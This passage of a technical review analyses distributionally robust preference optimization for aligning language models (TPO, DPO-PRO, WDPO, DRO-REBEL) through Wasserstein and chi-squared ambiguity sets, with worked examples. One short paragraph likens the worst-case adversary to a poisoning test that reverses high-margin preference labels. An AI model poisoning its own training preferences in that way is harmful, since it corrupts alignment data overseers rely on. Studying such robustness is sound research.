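The collected label can also be a probability between 0 and 1. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) start from the probability $q$ with which annotators prefer the first response of a pair, and let the adversary choose any probability within $r$ of $q$. They point out that this interval is a Wasserstein ball on the two labels with a flip cost of 1. Because the adversary can move the probability in either direction, it adds $r|m|$ to the loss, whichever response the model favours. To guarantee that both directions are available, they assume that every $q$ is at least $\delta$ from 0 and 1, and that $r<\delta$. A single annotator's vote, stored as probability 1, violates this assumption, so TPO's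 one-sided term applies instead.

For a fixed pair with $q>\tfrac12+r$, the best margin under this loss is $\log\frac{q-r}{1-q+r}$. At $q=0.8$ and $r=0.05$ the margin is 1.10, compared with 1.39 for $r=0$. If $q$ is within $r$ of one half, the best margin is zero, so the model does not learn weak preferences.

Li and colleagues also drop the fixed dataset. Their method samples both responses from the model during training and then obtains a label, so the responses change as training goes on, but the learner changes them, not the adversary. This addresses the difference between the collected answers and the model's own. It also adds a second way to lower the penalty, because besides shrinking the margin between two answers, the model can sample pairs that already have similar log-ratios.

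Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise allow uncertainty only in the preferences. Their method, DPO-PRO, uses a chi-squared ball around $q$, which contains every probability $p$ with

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

With only two labels this too is an interval, so it equals a Wasserstein ball whose radius $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ varies from pair to pair. At $\rho=0.04$ the radius is 0.10 for an evenly split pair, 0.06 at $q=0.9$ and 0.02 at $q=0.99$. The worst case adds this radius times $|m|$ to the loss, or less if $p$ reaches 0 or 1 first. At $q=1$ the radius is zero and DPO-PRO is ordinary DPO, so it treats a lone vote as certain, whereas TPO allows for up to $r$ of annotators contradicting it. DPO-PRO therefore needs graded preferences, such as the votes of several annotators, the scores of a reward model or repeated judgments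 by a language model. For datasets with one vote per pair, Kim and colleagues suggest first replacing 1 with $1-\epsilon$.

Kim and colleagues argue against joint balls in general. They say that developers control the process that produces prompts and responses, and that more data reduces the uncertainty about them, whereas annotators remain subjective and inconsistent however many comparisons one collects. A joint ball also lets the adversary put weight on highly unlikely prompts and responses, so the learner spends effort where it doesn't matter. The second point is hard to dispute for text. The first concerns sampling error, but Mandal and colleagues want to guard against changes in what users ask, and more data from today's users doesn't show what next year's users will ask. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)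 places the ball over reward functions rather than over preference records.

The noise in one of Kim and colleagues' experiments fits their set less well than one might expect. They mix a share $\alpha$ of reversed preferences into the true probability $q^\ast$, so the learner sees $(1-\alpha)q^\ast+\alpha(1-q^\ast)$. With $\alpha=0.2$, a pair at 0.9 drops to 0.74 and a pair at 0.5 does not change. The noise is therefore strongest on pairs with a clear winner, whereas the chi-squared ball is widest for pairs without one. The noise also moves probabilities toward one half, and when the model ranks a pair correctly, the worst case in the ball moves the probability further in the same direction. Kim and colleagues still report better robustness to noisy preferences than existing DPO variants, but this may be because their method produces smaller margins in general, not because the ball contains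 the true preferences.

### One budget for all labels

TPO, Li and colleagues and DPO-PRO all give each pair its own budget. A single Wasserstein ball over the whole dataset behaves differently, even when only labels can move. In the dual problem that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derive, label flips add the average of

$$\max(0,\;m_i-\eta\kappa)$$

to the loss. The adversary gains from flipping a record only if its margin exceeds $\eta\kappa$, so it starts with the largest margin and works down.

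If three records have margins of 2, 0.5 and −1, an adversary that can flip one third of the labels from a pooled budget reverses the first record completely and raises the mean loss by $2/3=0.667$. If each record has its own budget of one third, the adversary adds $2/3$ to the loss on the first record, $0.5/3$ on the second and nothing on the third, and the mean rises by 0.278.

| Share of labels the adversary may flip | Rise in mean loss, pooled | Rise in mean loss, per record |
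|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.042 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.278 |
| 2/3 | 0.833 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

If training could set every margin independently, the difference between a pooled and a per-record budget would disappear at the optimum. All margins would be equal, so the pooled adversary would gain equally from attacking any pair, and both losses would reach their minimum at a margin of $\log\frac{1-r}{r}$. In practice one set of parameters produces all the margins, and some pairs are much easier to separate than others. A pooled budget then holds back the easy pairs in particular, while a per-record budget pushes down every positive margin with the same force $r$.

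Xu and colleagues' experiment with emotions helps show which of the two resembles a change in what people want. They set the training labels with a reward that gives weight 0.1 to anger and 0.9 to fear, then test the models as the weight shifts toward anger. Suppose the first response in one pair is worse by 2 on anger and better by 1 on fear, and the first response in another pair is better by 2 on both. A model that fits the training labels well has margins of 0.7 and 2. When the weights change to 0.9 and 0.1, the reward differences become −1.7 and 2, so the preference reverses only in the first pair, whereas the pooled adversary would have flipped the second pair first.

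A per-record ball handles the same shift poorly. In the first pair, the probability of preferring the first response falls by 0.51, from 0.67 to 0.15. A radius that contains this change exceeds one half, which makes the best margin zero for every pair in the dataset. A pooled ball can contain the shift at a much smaller radius. If one pair in ten changes this much and the others stay the same, the distance is about $0.05\kappa$. A pooled ball can therefore contain preferences that change sharply on a few topics, but its worst case is likely to concern other topics.

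The pooled worst case matches deliberate sabotage. One poisoning test in TPO reverses the pairs with the largest margins under the reward model that produced the labels. The pooled adversary would flip the same pairs first if the trained model agreed with that reward model.

### Reversing a preference without its label

None of this requires the adversary to change a label. Suppose $\kappa$ is infinite but the responses can move. In a record $(s,a^1,a^2,1)$, the adversary writes $a^2$ in place of $a^1$ and $a^1$ in place of $a^2$. The label is still 1, but it now states the opposite preference. The margin changes sign and the loss rises by $m$, exactly as for a flip. If $D=c_A(a^1,a^2)$ is the distance between the two responses, the exchange costs $2D$. For a record whose responses can move, the price of a reversal is therefore at most

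$$\min(\kappa,\;2D),$$

and raising $\kappa$ above $2D$ has no effect on it.

With distance measured in changed words, exchanging "That is safe." and "I cannot say." takes 6 changes, three in each response, while exchanging "That is safe." and "That is unsafe." takes 2. Pairs of nearly identical responses therefore need the fewest changes to reverse, although a single corrected error can make the choice between them unusually clear. This distance also affects the order in which the adversary picks records. Suppose one pair differs by one word and has a margin of 0.4, and another differs by three words and has a margin of 0.9. With frozen labels and $p=1$, the adversary gains 0.20 per changed word by exchanging the responses in the first pair and 0.15 in the second, so it picks the pair with the smaller margin first. With frozen responses and the same distance for every label flip, it would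 pick the second pair first.

Copying one response over the other moves the record a distance of only $D$ and brings the margin to zero. At $p=1$, this always raises the loss less per word than exchanging the two responses. At $p=2$, the exchange uses $4D^2$ of the budget and the copy uses $D^2$, and copying is the better use of the budget when the margin is small. On the pair with margin 0.4, the copy raises the loss by 0.18 for a squared distance of 1, and the exchange raises it by 0.4 for a squared distance of 4. Under a squared distance, the adversary therefore erases weak preferences before it reverses them.

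Storing the data as prompt, preferred response and rejected response does not help. This form, which Xu and colleagues' training algorithm uses, has no label to attach $\kappa$ to, so a preference can be reversed only by exchanging the two responses. A different finite metric cannot guarantee a fixed minimum cost for a reversal either, because the triangle inequality limits that cost to the sum of the costs of the edits that lead to it. The cost need not be a metric, so a designer could add a penalty to the exact exchange, but the adversary would then avoid it by exchanging the responses and changing one more word. The penalty would have to cover every record that expresses roughly the opposite preference, and recognizing those records requires a measure of meaning.

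TPO prevents this by keeping the responses fixed, but the prompt can still change, and a changed prompt can make a sound preference wrong. TPO's ambiguity set pairs a new prompt with responses drawn for that prompt, but its training objective perturbs the prompt's embedding and keeps the original pair of responses. The equivalent change in text would turn "Can I drink the tap water here?" into "Can I drink the sea water here?" and keep "That is safe." as the preferred answer.

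## When the worst case equals a Lipschitz penalty

Finding the worst-case dataset exactly requires a search over all texts for every record. At order $p=1$, the worst-case loss has an upper bound that avoids this search because it needs only the steepest slope of the loss in the ground metric. For log-linear policies, the bound equals the worst case if the adversary is allowed to use feature vectors that no text has.

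### A bound from the steepest slope

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the loss is the largest ratio between a difference in loss and the distance that produces it:

$$L=\sup_{z\neq z'}\frac{|l(z')-l(z)|}{d(z,z')}.$$

Moving a unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$ raises the loss by at most $L\,d(z,z')$. The average distance cannot exceed $\rho$, so for every distribution $P$ in the ball

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[l]\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n l(z_i)+\rho L.$$

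The bound also holds for higher orders if $W_p$ includes the $p$-th root, because $W_1$ never exceeds $W_p$.

The three-record example from earlier illustrates how loose the bound can be. Among the moves available in that example, the largest gain per unit of distance is 0.8 under the first metric (record B) and 3.0 under the second (record C).

| Radius | Rise, first metric | Bound | Rise, second metric | Bound |
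|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.800 | 1.333 | 3.000 |
| 7/3 | 1.600 | 1.867 | 1.600 | 7.000 |

The bound is exact until the adversary has used up its steepest move. After that it overestimates the rise in loss, because it grows by the same amount with every further unit of distance. The full definition of $L$ also covers pairs of records that are both far from the data, so a steep change in the loss near a text that nobody would write can make the bound large.

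### Log-linear policies turn DPO into logistic regression

Suppose the trained policy is log-linear, as in Xu and colleagues' theory, and the reference policy has the same form, with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. The normalizing sums are the same for both responses to a prompt and cancel in the margin. Let $x=\psi(s,a^1)-\psi(s,a^2)$ as before, and write the label as $y=+1$ if the annotator preferred the first response and $y=-1$ otherwise. Then

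$$m=y\,v^\top x,\qquad v=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}),\qquad l=\log(1+e^{-y\,v^\top x}).$$

This is logistic regression with feature vector $x$ and weight vector $v$, so the theory of robust logistic regression applies.

Let the ground metric be $\|x-x'\|$ for any norm, with an infinite cost for changing the label, and let $x$ move anywhere in Euclidean space. The dual norm $\|v\|_*$ is the largest value of $v^\top u$ over all $u$ with $\|u\|\le1$, which is the fastest that $v^\top x$ can change per unit of distance. The log loss changes by less than one unit when the margin changes by one unit. Hence $L\le\|v\|_*$, and the worst-case loss is at most

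$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n l(z_i)+\rho\,\beta\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|_*.$$

To show that the adversary can get arbitrarily close to this value, take a share $\epsilon$ of the total probability from a record with margin $m$ and move it a distance $\rho/\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. This uses the whole budget. The new margin is $m-\rho\|v\|_*/\epsilon$, and the log loss is never smaller than minus the margin, so the average loss rises by at least

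$$\epsilon\left(\frac{\rho\|v\|_*}{\epsilon}-m-\log(1+e^{-m})\right)=\rho\|v\|_*-\epsilon\log(1+e^{m}).$$

The last term vanishes as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the robust loss equals the DPO loss plus the penalty. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved this for logistic regression in 2015. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017), Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani extended the result to any convex loss with a bounded slope, building the limiting distributions in the same way.

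### Where the adversary sends the records

Consider a dataset of one record with margin 0.139, and let $\beta=0.1$, $\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|=5$ in the Euclidean norm, and $\rho=0.2$. The penalty is then $0.2\times0.1\times5=0.100$.

| Share of the record moved | Distance | Loss at the destination | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.674 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.214 | 0.059 |
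| 0.01 | 20 | 9.861 | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 99.861 | 0.099 |

Xu and colleagues assume feature vectors of norm at most 1, so $x$ has norm at most 2 and no record can move farther than 4. Moving a record 20 or 200 would therefore require feature vectors that no text has. With more records, the adversary does not need to split one. In a dataset of 10,000, it can use the same budget by moving a single record a distance of 2,000.

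The log loss causes these extreme moves. Its slope is only about one half near a margin of zero, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that it reaches its steepest slope only at infinity. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, already has slope 1 at every margin below 1. If all margins are below 1, shifting every record by $\rho$ would produce the full penalty under the hinge loss. Under the log loss, the same modest shift produces about half of the penalty, and the rest comes from impossible records.

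When the features are bounded, the penalty is only an upper bound on the worst-case increase in average loss. Suppose $x$ must stay within a ball of radius 2 and the record's $x$ points in the same direction as $v$. The lowest margin the adversary can reach is −1, at a distance of 2.278, where the loss is 1.313. Its best plan moves 8.8% of the record's probability mass there, which raises the average loss by 0.060, so the penalty of 0.100 is two thirds too large. Recomputing $L$ over the ball gives a tighter bound of 0.073. There is no simple exact formula in this case, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe the logistic problem on a compact set as intractable, although a decomposition algorithm can handle it. Real texts restrict the adversary further because they occupy only a discrete set of points in the ball.

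### How the metric enters the penalty

The ground metric affects the penalty only through the dual norm. As Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues observe, the penalty on a weight vector is largest when moving probability in its direction is cheapest. Take two features, one for how cautious a response is and one for how long it is, and let the distance be $c_1|x_1-x_1'|+c_2|x_2-x_2'|$. The dual norm is then

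$$\|v\|_*=\max\left(\frac{|v_1|}{c_1},\,\frac{|v_2|}{c_2}\right).$$

For $v=(0.3,\,0.1)$ and $c_1=c_2=1$, the larger weight, on caution, determines the norm, which is 0.3. If $c_2$ falls to 0.1, the norm rises to 1.0, and the model can lower the penalty only by relying less on length. A designer who wants the model to ignore a feature can therefore give it a small $c_i$, so that changing the feature adds little to the distance between texts.

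The adversary moves the features of the two responses but keeps the old label, as if annotators would still prefer a response after it had changed into a different one. The penalty therefore does not represent annotators who have changed their minds.

### Adding a price for reversed labels

The simple bound is useless when the label-flip cost $\kappa$ is finite, because $L$ is then infinite. Reversing the label of a record with margin $m$ raises the loss by $m$ at a distance of $\kappa$, and margins have no upper limit when $x$ can move anywhere. The dual problem still has a finite value because it includes only increases in loss measured from the collected records.

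If the adversary keeps the label of record $i$, moving $x$ ever farther gains almost $\|v\|_*$ per unit of distance. At a price $\eta$ below $\|v\|_*$ its surplus has no limit, and at any higher price it does best to leave $x$ alone. If it reverses the label, it gains $m_i$ and pays $\eta\kappa$. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\min_{\eta\,\ge\,\beta\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|_*}\;\left\{\eta\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\,l(z_i)+\max(0,\;m_i-\eta\kappa)\Big]\right\}.$$

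The term $\max(0,m_i-\eta\kappa)$ also appears when only labels can move, but in that case $\eta$ can fall to zero. Here the features can move too, which keeps $\eta$ at or above $\|v\|_*$.

That floor can make label flips irrelevant. By the definition of the dual norm, $m_i\le\|v\|_*\|x_i\|$, so if $\kappa\ge\|x_i\|$ the adversary never gains by reversing record $i$. Under Xu and colleagues' assumption on the features, $\|x_i\|$ is at most 2, so every $\kappa\ge 2$ gives the same loss as $\kappa=\infty$. For example, let $\|v\|_*=1$ and take three records with margins 2, 0.5 and −1.

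| Label-flip cost $\kappa$ | Rise at $\rho=0.2$ | Rise at $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.267 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.833 |

At $\kappa=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the adversary completely reverses the first record's preference. This raises the expected loss by 2/3 and reduces the remaining budget from 1/2 to 1/6, which the adversary uses to change features. At $\kappa=2$ or more, the worst case need not contain any reversed preferences, because moving to impossible feature vectors raises the loss at least as much per unit of budget. Setting $\kappa=5$ to allow for some disagreement among annotators therefore gives the same objective as ruling it out.

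### Why the reference policy is always safe

The penalty is zero at $\theta=\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for any policy class, not only log-linear policies. When the trained model equals the reference policy, as it does at the start of training, every possible record has a margin of zero and a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The loss is therefore the same for every dataset in the ball, whatever the radius or metric.

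The optimal robust model therefore never has a worst-case loss above 0.693. The worst-case loss of any other model never decreases as the radius grows, so at some radius the reference policy may become the best choice. At $p=1$, a radius equal to the average distance between the two responses in a pair is enough, because the adversary can then make the responses in every pair identical, which gives every model a loss of 0.693. A radius of $\kappa/2$ is also enough, because the adversary can then reverse the preference for half of each record's probability, so the best margin is zero.

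The Lipschitz penalty can bring the model back to the reference policy much sooner. At $v=0$ the gradient of the average DPO loss is minus one half of the average of $y_ix_i$, while the penalty $\rho\|v\|_*$ has a corner there. The optimum is exactly $v=0$ when

$$\rho\;\ge\;\frac12\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i\right\|.$$

The two records from earlier have feature differences of (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.1) for caution and length, and both have label +1. The annotators disagree about caution, and the average difference is (0, 0.15). Under the Lipschitz penalty, a radius of 0.075 is enough to stop all learning. With bounded features, the exact worst case requires twice that radius, 0.15, because the slope of the loss near a margin of zero is one half, while the penalty uses the maximum slope of one. At a radius of 0.15, the adversary can equalize the lengths within each pair, which leaves only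 the two opposite votes on caution.

The DPO loss measures change from the reference policy, not the quality of the answers, so the reference policy can have a loss of 0.693 on a population it serves badly. Suppose it answers "That is safe." nine times out of ten, and the new users live where the tap water is unsafe. Its loss on their preference records is still 0.693. A larger radius makes the model change less, which helps these users only if the changes DPO would have made were bad for them.

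### DRO-REBEL and a squared loss

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, put a Wasserstein ball around a different loss. Their method, DRO-REBEL, is a robust version of REBEL, an algorithm that learns how much better one response is than another instead of which one won. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model or another scoring rule rates them. A record is $(s,a^1,a^2,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores. With step size $\tau$, the loss is

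$$\ell(z;\theta)=\left(\frac1\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1\mid s)}{\pi_t(a^1\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^2\mid s)}{\pi_t(a^2\mid s)}\right]-\Delta r\right)^2.$$

Their definition of the Wasserstein distance requires only a pseudometric on these records, so two different records may be at distance zero. A distance that ignored $\Delta r$ would qualify, but the adversary could then change the scores without increasing the Wasserstein distance and raise the loss without limit. A usable distance must therefore penalize changes in $\Delta r$, just as the distance for DPO must penalize label flips.

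At the start of a round, $\pi_\theta=\pi_t$, so the loss of a record is $\Delta r^2$ rather than the constant it was at the reference policy. An adversary that can change $\Delta r$ can therefore raise the loss. If the adversary can change only the texts, the loss stays at $\Delta r^2$, and the current policy is again a safe choice for that round.

The squared loss also rules out the Lipschitz penalty when scores or features have no bounds. Its slope grows without limit, so at $p=1$ the worst-case loss is infinite. Sahu and Wells use $p=2$ for their practical algorithm. If the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the robust objective equals

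$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\|_2^2}$$

up to an error of order $1/n$. The steepest slope anywhere gives way to the root mean square slope at the collected records, so the objective no longer depends on records infinitely far away.

In one case that can be solved exactly, the approximation is too small by $\rho^2$. The adversary in this case can change only the scores, at a cost of $|\Delta r-\Delta r'|$. At $p=2$ the worst-case loss is $(E+\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the radius and $E$ is the root mean square of the prediction errors $e_i$ on the records. The approximation gives $E^2+2\rho E$. For errors of 1 and 2 and a radius of 0.1, the exact loss is 2.826 and the approximation is 2.816.

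Both expressions are smallest when $E$ is smallest, so allowing for shifts in the scores alone leads to the same model as ordinary REBEL, however large the radius. If the scores are instead fixed and the texts' features can move freely, the worst-case loss for log-linear policies is $(E+\rho\|\theta-\theta_t\|_*/\tau)^2$, where $\theta_t$ are the parameters of $\pi_t$. The extra term again keeps the model close to $\pi_t$.

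The theorem assumes that the radius shrinks as $n$ grows. This suits a radius meant to cover sampling error, but the theorem does not apply to a fixed radius chosen to account for a difference between two populations of users.

Like Xu and colleagues, Sahu and Wells assume that the data cover the features under every distribution in the ball, and they need this in every round. They criticize a different step of the earlier WDPO analysis. Xu and colleagues prove that the empirical loss converges for a fixed model, then apply the result to the model that the data selected, which requires a bound that holds for all models at once. Sahu and Wells supply such a bound for DRO-REBEL. In their test on held-out comparisons with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the Wasserstein version raised the win rate from 73.8% for REBEL to 76.1%. A chi-squared version, whose adversary can only reweight the collected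 records, reached 77.3%.

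## The gradient penalty used to train language models

The Lipschitz penalty requires the steepest slope of the loss over all possible records. For a log-linear policy, that slope is a norm of the parameters, but for a neural language model it is impractical to compute. WDPO therefore uses order $p=2$. When the radius is small, the worst case at this order depends only on the slopes at the collected records, as it does in DRO-REBEL.

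### From small shifts to a penalty

Suppose for now that records are points in Euclidean space, so that the adversary can shift record $z_i$ by any small vector. Let $u_i=\|\nabla_z l(z_i;\theta)\|$ be the size of the loss gradient at that record. This gradient is taken with respect to the data, with the model's parameters held fixed. A shift of length $t_i$ raises the loss by at most about $u_i t_i$, which it does when it points along the gradient. The adversary's problem is then

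$$\max_{t_i\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^2\le\rho^2.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the maximum is $\rho U$, where $U$ is the root mean square of the $u_i$, and the adversary reaches it with shifts $t_i=\rho u_i/U$. This gives

$$\max_{P\,:\,W_2(P,P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[l]\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n l(z_i;\theta)+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z l(z_i;\theta)\|^2}.$$

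The dual gives the same result and also the value of the multiplier $\eta$. For a given $\eta$, the shift length $t$ that maximizes $u_it-\eta t^2$ for record $i$ is $u_i/(2\eta)$, and the maximum is $u_i^2/(4\eta)$. Minimizing $\eta\rho^2+U^2/(4\eta)$ over $\eta$ gives $\eta=U/(2\rho)$ and a minimum of $\rho U$.

In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) prove the approximation for every order $p$. The penalty is the radius times an average of the gradient norms, and the order determines which average. Suppose three records have gradient norms 1, 5 and 7, and the radius is 0.1. At $p=2$ the average is the root mean square, which is 5, so the penalty is 0.5. At $p=\infty$ the radius limits each record's shift separately instead of the average shift. The average is then the ordinary mean, about 4.33, so the penalty is about 0.43.

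| Order | Shifts | Rise in mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 0, 0, 0.30 | 0.700 |
| $p=2$ | 0.02, 0.10, 0.14 | 0.500 |
| $p=\infty$ | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.433 |

At $p=2$ the adversary shifts every record a little, and shifts records further where the loss is steeper. Gao and colleagues note that engineers used gradient penalties as heuristics, for example to make image classifiers robust to small perturbations, before anyone derived them this way.

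For the log-linear record from the previous section, the penalty is close to the exact worst-case increase in loss at a radius of 0.2, but less so at a radius of 2. The record has margin 0.139 and $\beta\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|=0.5$, so its gradient norm is $0.5\,\sigma(-0.139)=0.233$ and the penalty at radius 0.2 is 0.0465. If the features can move freely, the exact worst case at $p=2$ shifts the whole record by 0.2 and raises the loss by 0.0478. At radius 2, the penalty is 0.465 and the exact increase is 0.588.

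### What the theorem requires

To justify the penalty, Xu and colleagues cite a theorem from Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*, the published successor of the 2017 paper. At $p=2$ the difference between the exact rise and $\rho U$ is of order $\rho^2$. If the radius shrinks as $\rho_n=\rho_0/\sqrt n$, the penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the error like $1/n$. In a preprint of the paper, Gao and colleagues state these conditions for smooth losses at $p=2$:

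- The records are independent draws from one distribution and lie in a space with a norm, such as Euclidean space.
- The loss is differentiable in the record. Over short distances its gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance, with a bounded factor.
- Over long distances the gradient changes by at most a constant plus a multiple of the distance. The loss then grows no faster than quadratically, which keeps the worst case finite.
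- The constant $\rho_0$ is below some threshold.

Losses with kinks need further conditions, mainly that few records lie close to a kink. Xu and colleagues train GPT-2 and Llama models, which have smooth activation functions, so kinks are not a problem. It is harder to bound how fast the gradient changes for a deep network, and the bound may be very large.

Text does not satisfy the first condition. If distance counts changed words, any two different texts are at least 1 apart, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the text. The 2022 version extends the theory to spaces without a norm by defining a local slope, the limit of the increase in loss per unit of distance as one record approaches another. But Gao and colleagues define this slope on spaces "without isolated points", and under an edit distance every string is an isolated point.

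The worst case still exists when distance is counted in whole words, but the adversary cannot make small moves, so it moves a small share of probability by a whole word. With $p=2$, moving a share $\epsilon$ by one word uses $\epsilon$ of the budget $\rho^2$. At small radii, the mean loss therefore rises by $\rho^2$ times the largest gain in loss per squared word of distance, with no term proportional to $\rho$. When the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, this increase is of order $1/n$, the same order as the error in the theorem. WDPO avoids this by taking the gradient over token embeddings, the vectors by which a model represents tokens at its input layer. These can shift by small amounts, but the adversary then moves vectors instead of words.

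As with DRO-REBEL, the shrinking radius cannot cover a fixed difference between two populations. The squared shifts add up to at most $n\rho_n^2=\rho_0^2$ over the entire dataset, however many records it has. With $\rho_0=1$ and distance measured in words, the adversary can change only one word in one record. If a new population's data differed by one word in a tenth of the records, the radius would have to be 0.316 at every $n$ to cover the difference.

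Labels have the same problem as words. Reversing a preference with margin $m$ raises the loss by $m$ at a squared distance of $\kappa^2$, so at small radii label flips can add only a term of order $\rho^2$, which the approximation drops for any positive $\kappa$. WDPO's penalty therefore has no term for reversed preferences, even though the method is meant to protect against changes in preferences.

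### Algorithm 1 and the loss actually trained

Xu and colleagues turn the approximation into a training loop, their Algorithm 1. It takes the preference records, the reference policy, a robustness parameter $\rho_o$ and a learning rate. It then repeats four steps until the model converges:

1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss.
2. Compute the penalty $\rho_o\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z l(z;\theta)\|_2^2\big)^{1/2}$.
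3. Add the two.
4. Update the parameters by a gradient step on the sum.

When many processors share the work, each one averages over only a few records before taking the square root in step 2. Xu and colleagues found that this makes the penalty noisy and unstable. It also biases the penalty. If each of the three records above sits on its own processor, each processor computes the root of a single squared norm, and the average is 4.33, the penalty for $p=\infty$, instead of 5.

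Their solution is to drop the root. Since $\sqrt x<x$ for $x>1$, they write, the mean squared norm is an upper bound on its root, and they train on

$$l(z_i;\theta)+\rho_o\,\|\nabla_z l(z_i;\theta)\|_2^2.$$

Each record now has its own penalty, so the processors need not exchange anything.

The inequality is correct, but it applies only to mean squared norms above 1. At a mean squared norm of 0.25, the square root is 0.5, so the supposed upper bound is half the quantity it should bound. Training also starts with a mean squared norm below 1. When the model equals the reference policy, the loss is the same for every record, so the gradient is exactly zero, provided that differentiation also passes through the reference policy, as the formula requires.

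Whether $x$ exceeds 1 also depends on the units of distance. Making every distance ten times larger divides all gradient norms by ten, so a mean squared norm of 25 becomes 0.25. The inequality then no longer holds, although neither the model nor the data has changed. Under the root penalty, multiplying the radius by ten restores the old objective. Under the squared penalty, $\rho_o$ has to grow a hundredfold, so it cannot be a distance.

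Xu and colleagues could easily have kept the root. Its parameter gradient equals that of the squared penalty with the coefficient $\rho_o/(2U)$ in place of $\rho_o$, so the processors would only have to share one number, $U$. The group already averages losses across processors for its KL version of DPO.

### The coefficient is a price

The squared penalty has a better justification than the inequality. Fix the dual multiplier $\eta$ instead of the radius. Each record's contribution to the robust loss is then its own loss plus the surplus $\|\nabla_z l\|^2/(4\eta)$, up to first order. This is the loss that Xu and colleagues train, with

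$$\rho_o=\frac{1}{4\eta},\qquad\text{shift of record } i=\frac{u_i}{2\eta}=2\rho_o u_i.$$

Their value $\rho_o=0.005$ corresponds to a penalty of 50 per unit of squared distance, and $\rho_o=0.01$ to a penalty of 25. Fixing the penalty is a recognized variant of the problem, and Gao and colleagues credit Volpi and colleagues (2018) with an asymptotic equivalence for this variant.

As an illustration, let $\beta=0.01$ and $m=0$, and suppose $h=m/\beta$, the difference between the two log-ratios, has a gradient of norm 1000. The margin's gradient then has norm 10 and the loss gradient has norm 5. With $\rho_o=0.005$, the squared penalty is 0.125 and the implied shift is 0.05. The adversary gains $5\times0.05=0.25$ from this shift, minus $50\times0.05^2=0.125$ for the distance moved. With the square root, the penalty computed on this record alone would be 0.025.

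| Gradient norm of $h$ | Gradient norm of the loss | Squared penalty | Penalty with the root | Implied shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1000 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 4000 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The first-order approximation becomes unreliable towards the bottom of the table. If the margin is linear in the shift, the exact surplus at a transport penalty of 50 is 0.166 in the third row and 7.3 in the fourth. The loss steepens as the margin falls, and at a gradient norm of 4000 this penalty is too low to keep the adversary near the record.

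Fixing the penalty coefficient $\rho_o$ does not fix the radius of the ambiguity set. The implied radius is the root mean square shift, $2\rho_oU$, which starts at zero and changes with the gradients during training. If all gradient norms double, the radius doubles. The final model can still be robust, because a stationary point of the squared objective is also a stationary point of the root objective at radius $2\rho_oU$, with $U$ measured at that model. A developer can therefore calculate the radius after training, but two runs with the same $\rho_o$ will generally end with different radii.

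Adding roughly $\max(0,\,m-\eta\kappa^2)$ to each record's loss would bring preference reversals back with almost no extra computation, because DPO already computes the margin $m$. At $\eta=50$, flipping a label raises the robust loss only if the margin exceeds about $50\kappa^2$. That threshold is far above the margins of a few units in the earlier examples if $\kappa=1$, but only about 0.5 if $\kappa=0.1$.

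### Which pairs feel the penalty

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the record is

$$\nabla_z l=-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_z m=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_z h,$$

so the squared penalty is $\rho_o\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)^2\,\|\nabla_z h\|^2$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight that DPO already puts on each record's parameter gradient, and here it enters squared. With the values of the illustrative example, the penalty falls quickly as the margin grows:

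| Margin | $\sigma(-m)$ | Squared penalty | Implied shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.388 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.0071 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.00016 | 0.0018 |

An adversary with one budget for flipping labels does the reverse, starting with the pairs that have the largest margins. If a new population reverses its preference on the pair with margin 4, the loss on that pair rises from 0.018 to 4.018, but the penalty did almost nothing to prepare the model for this.

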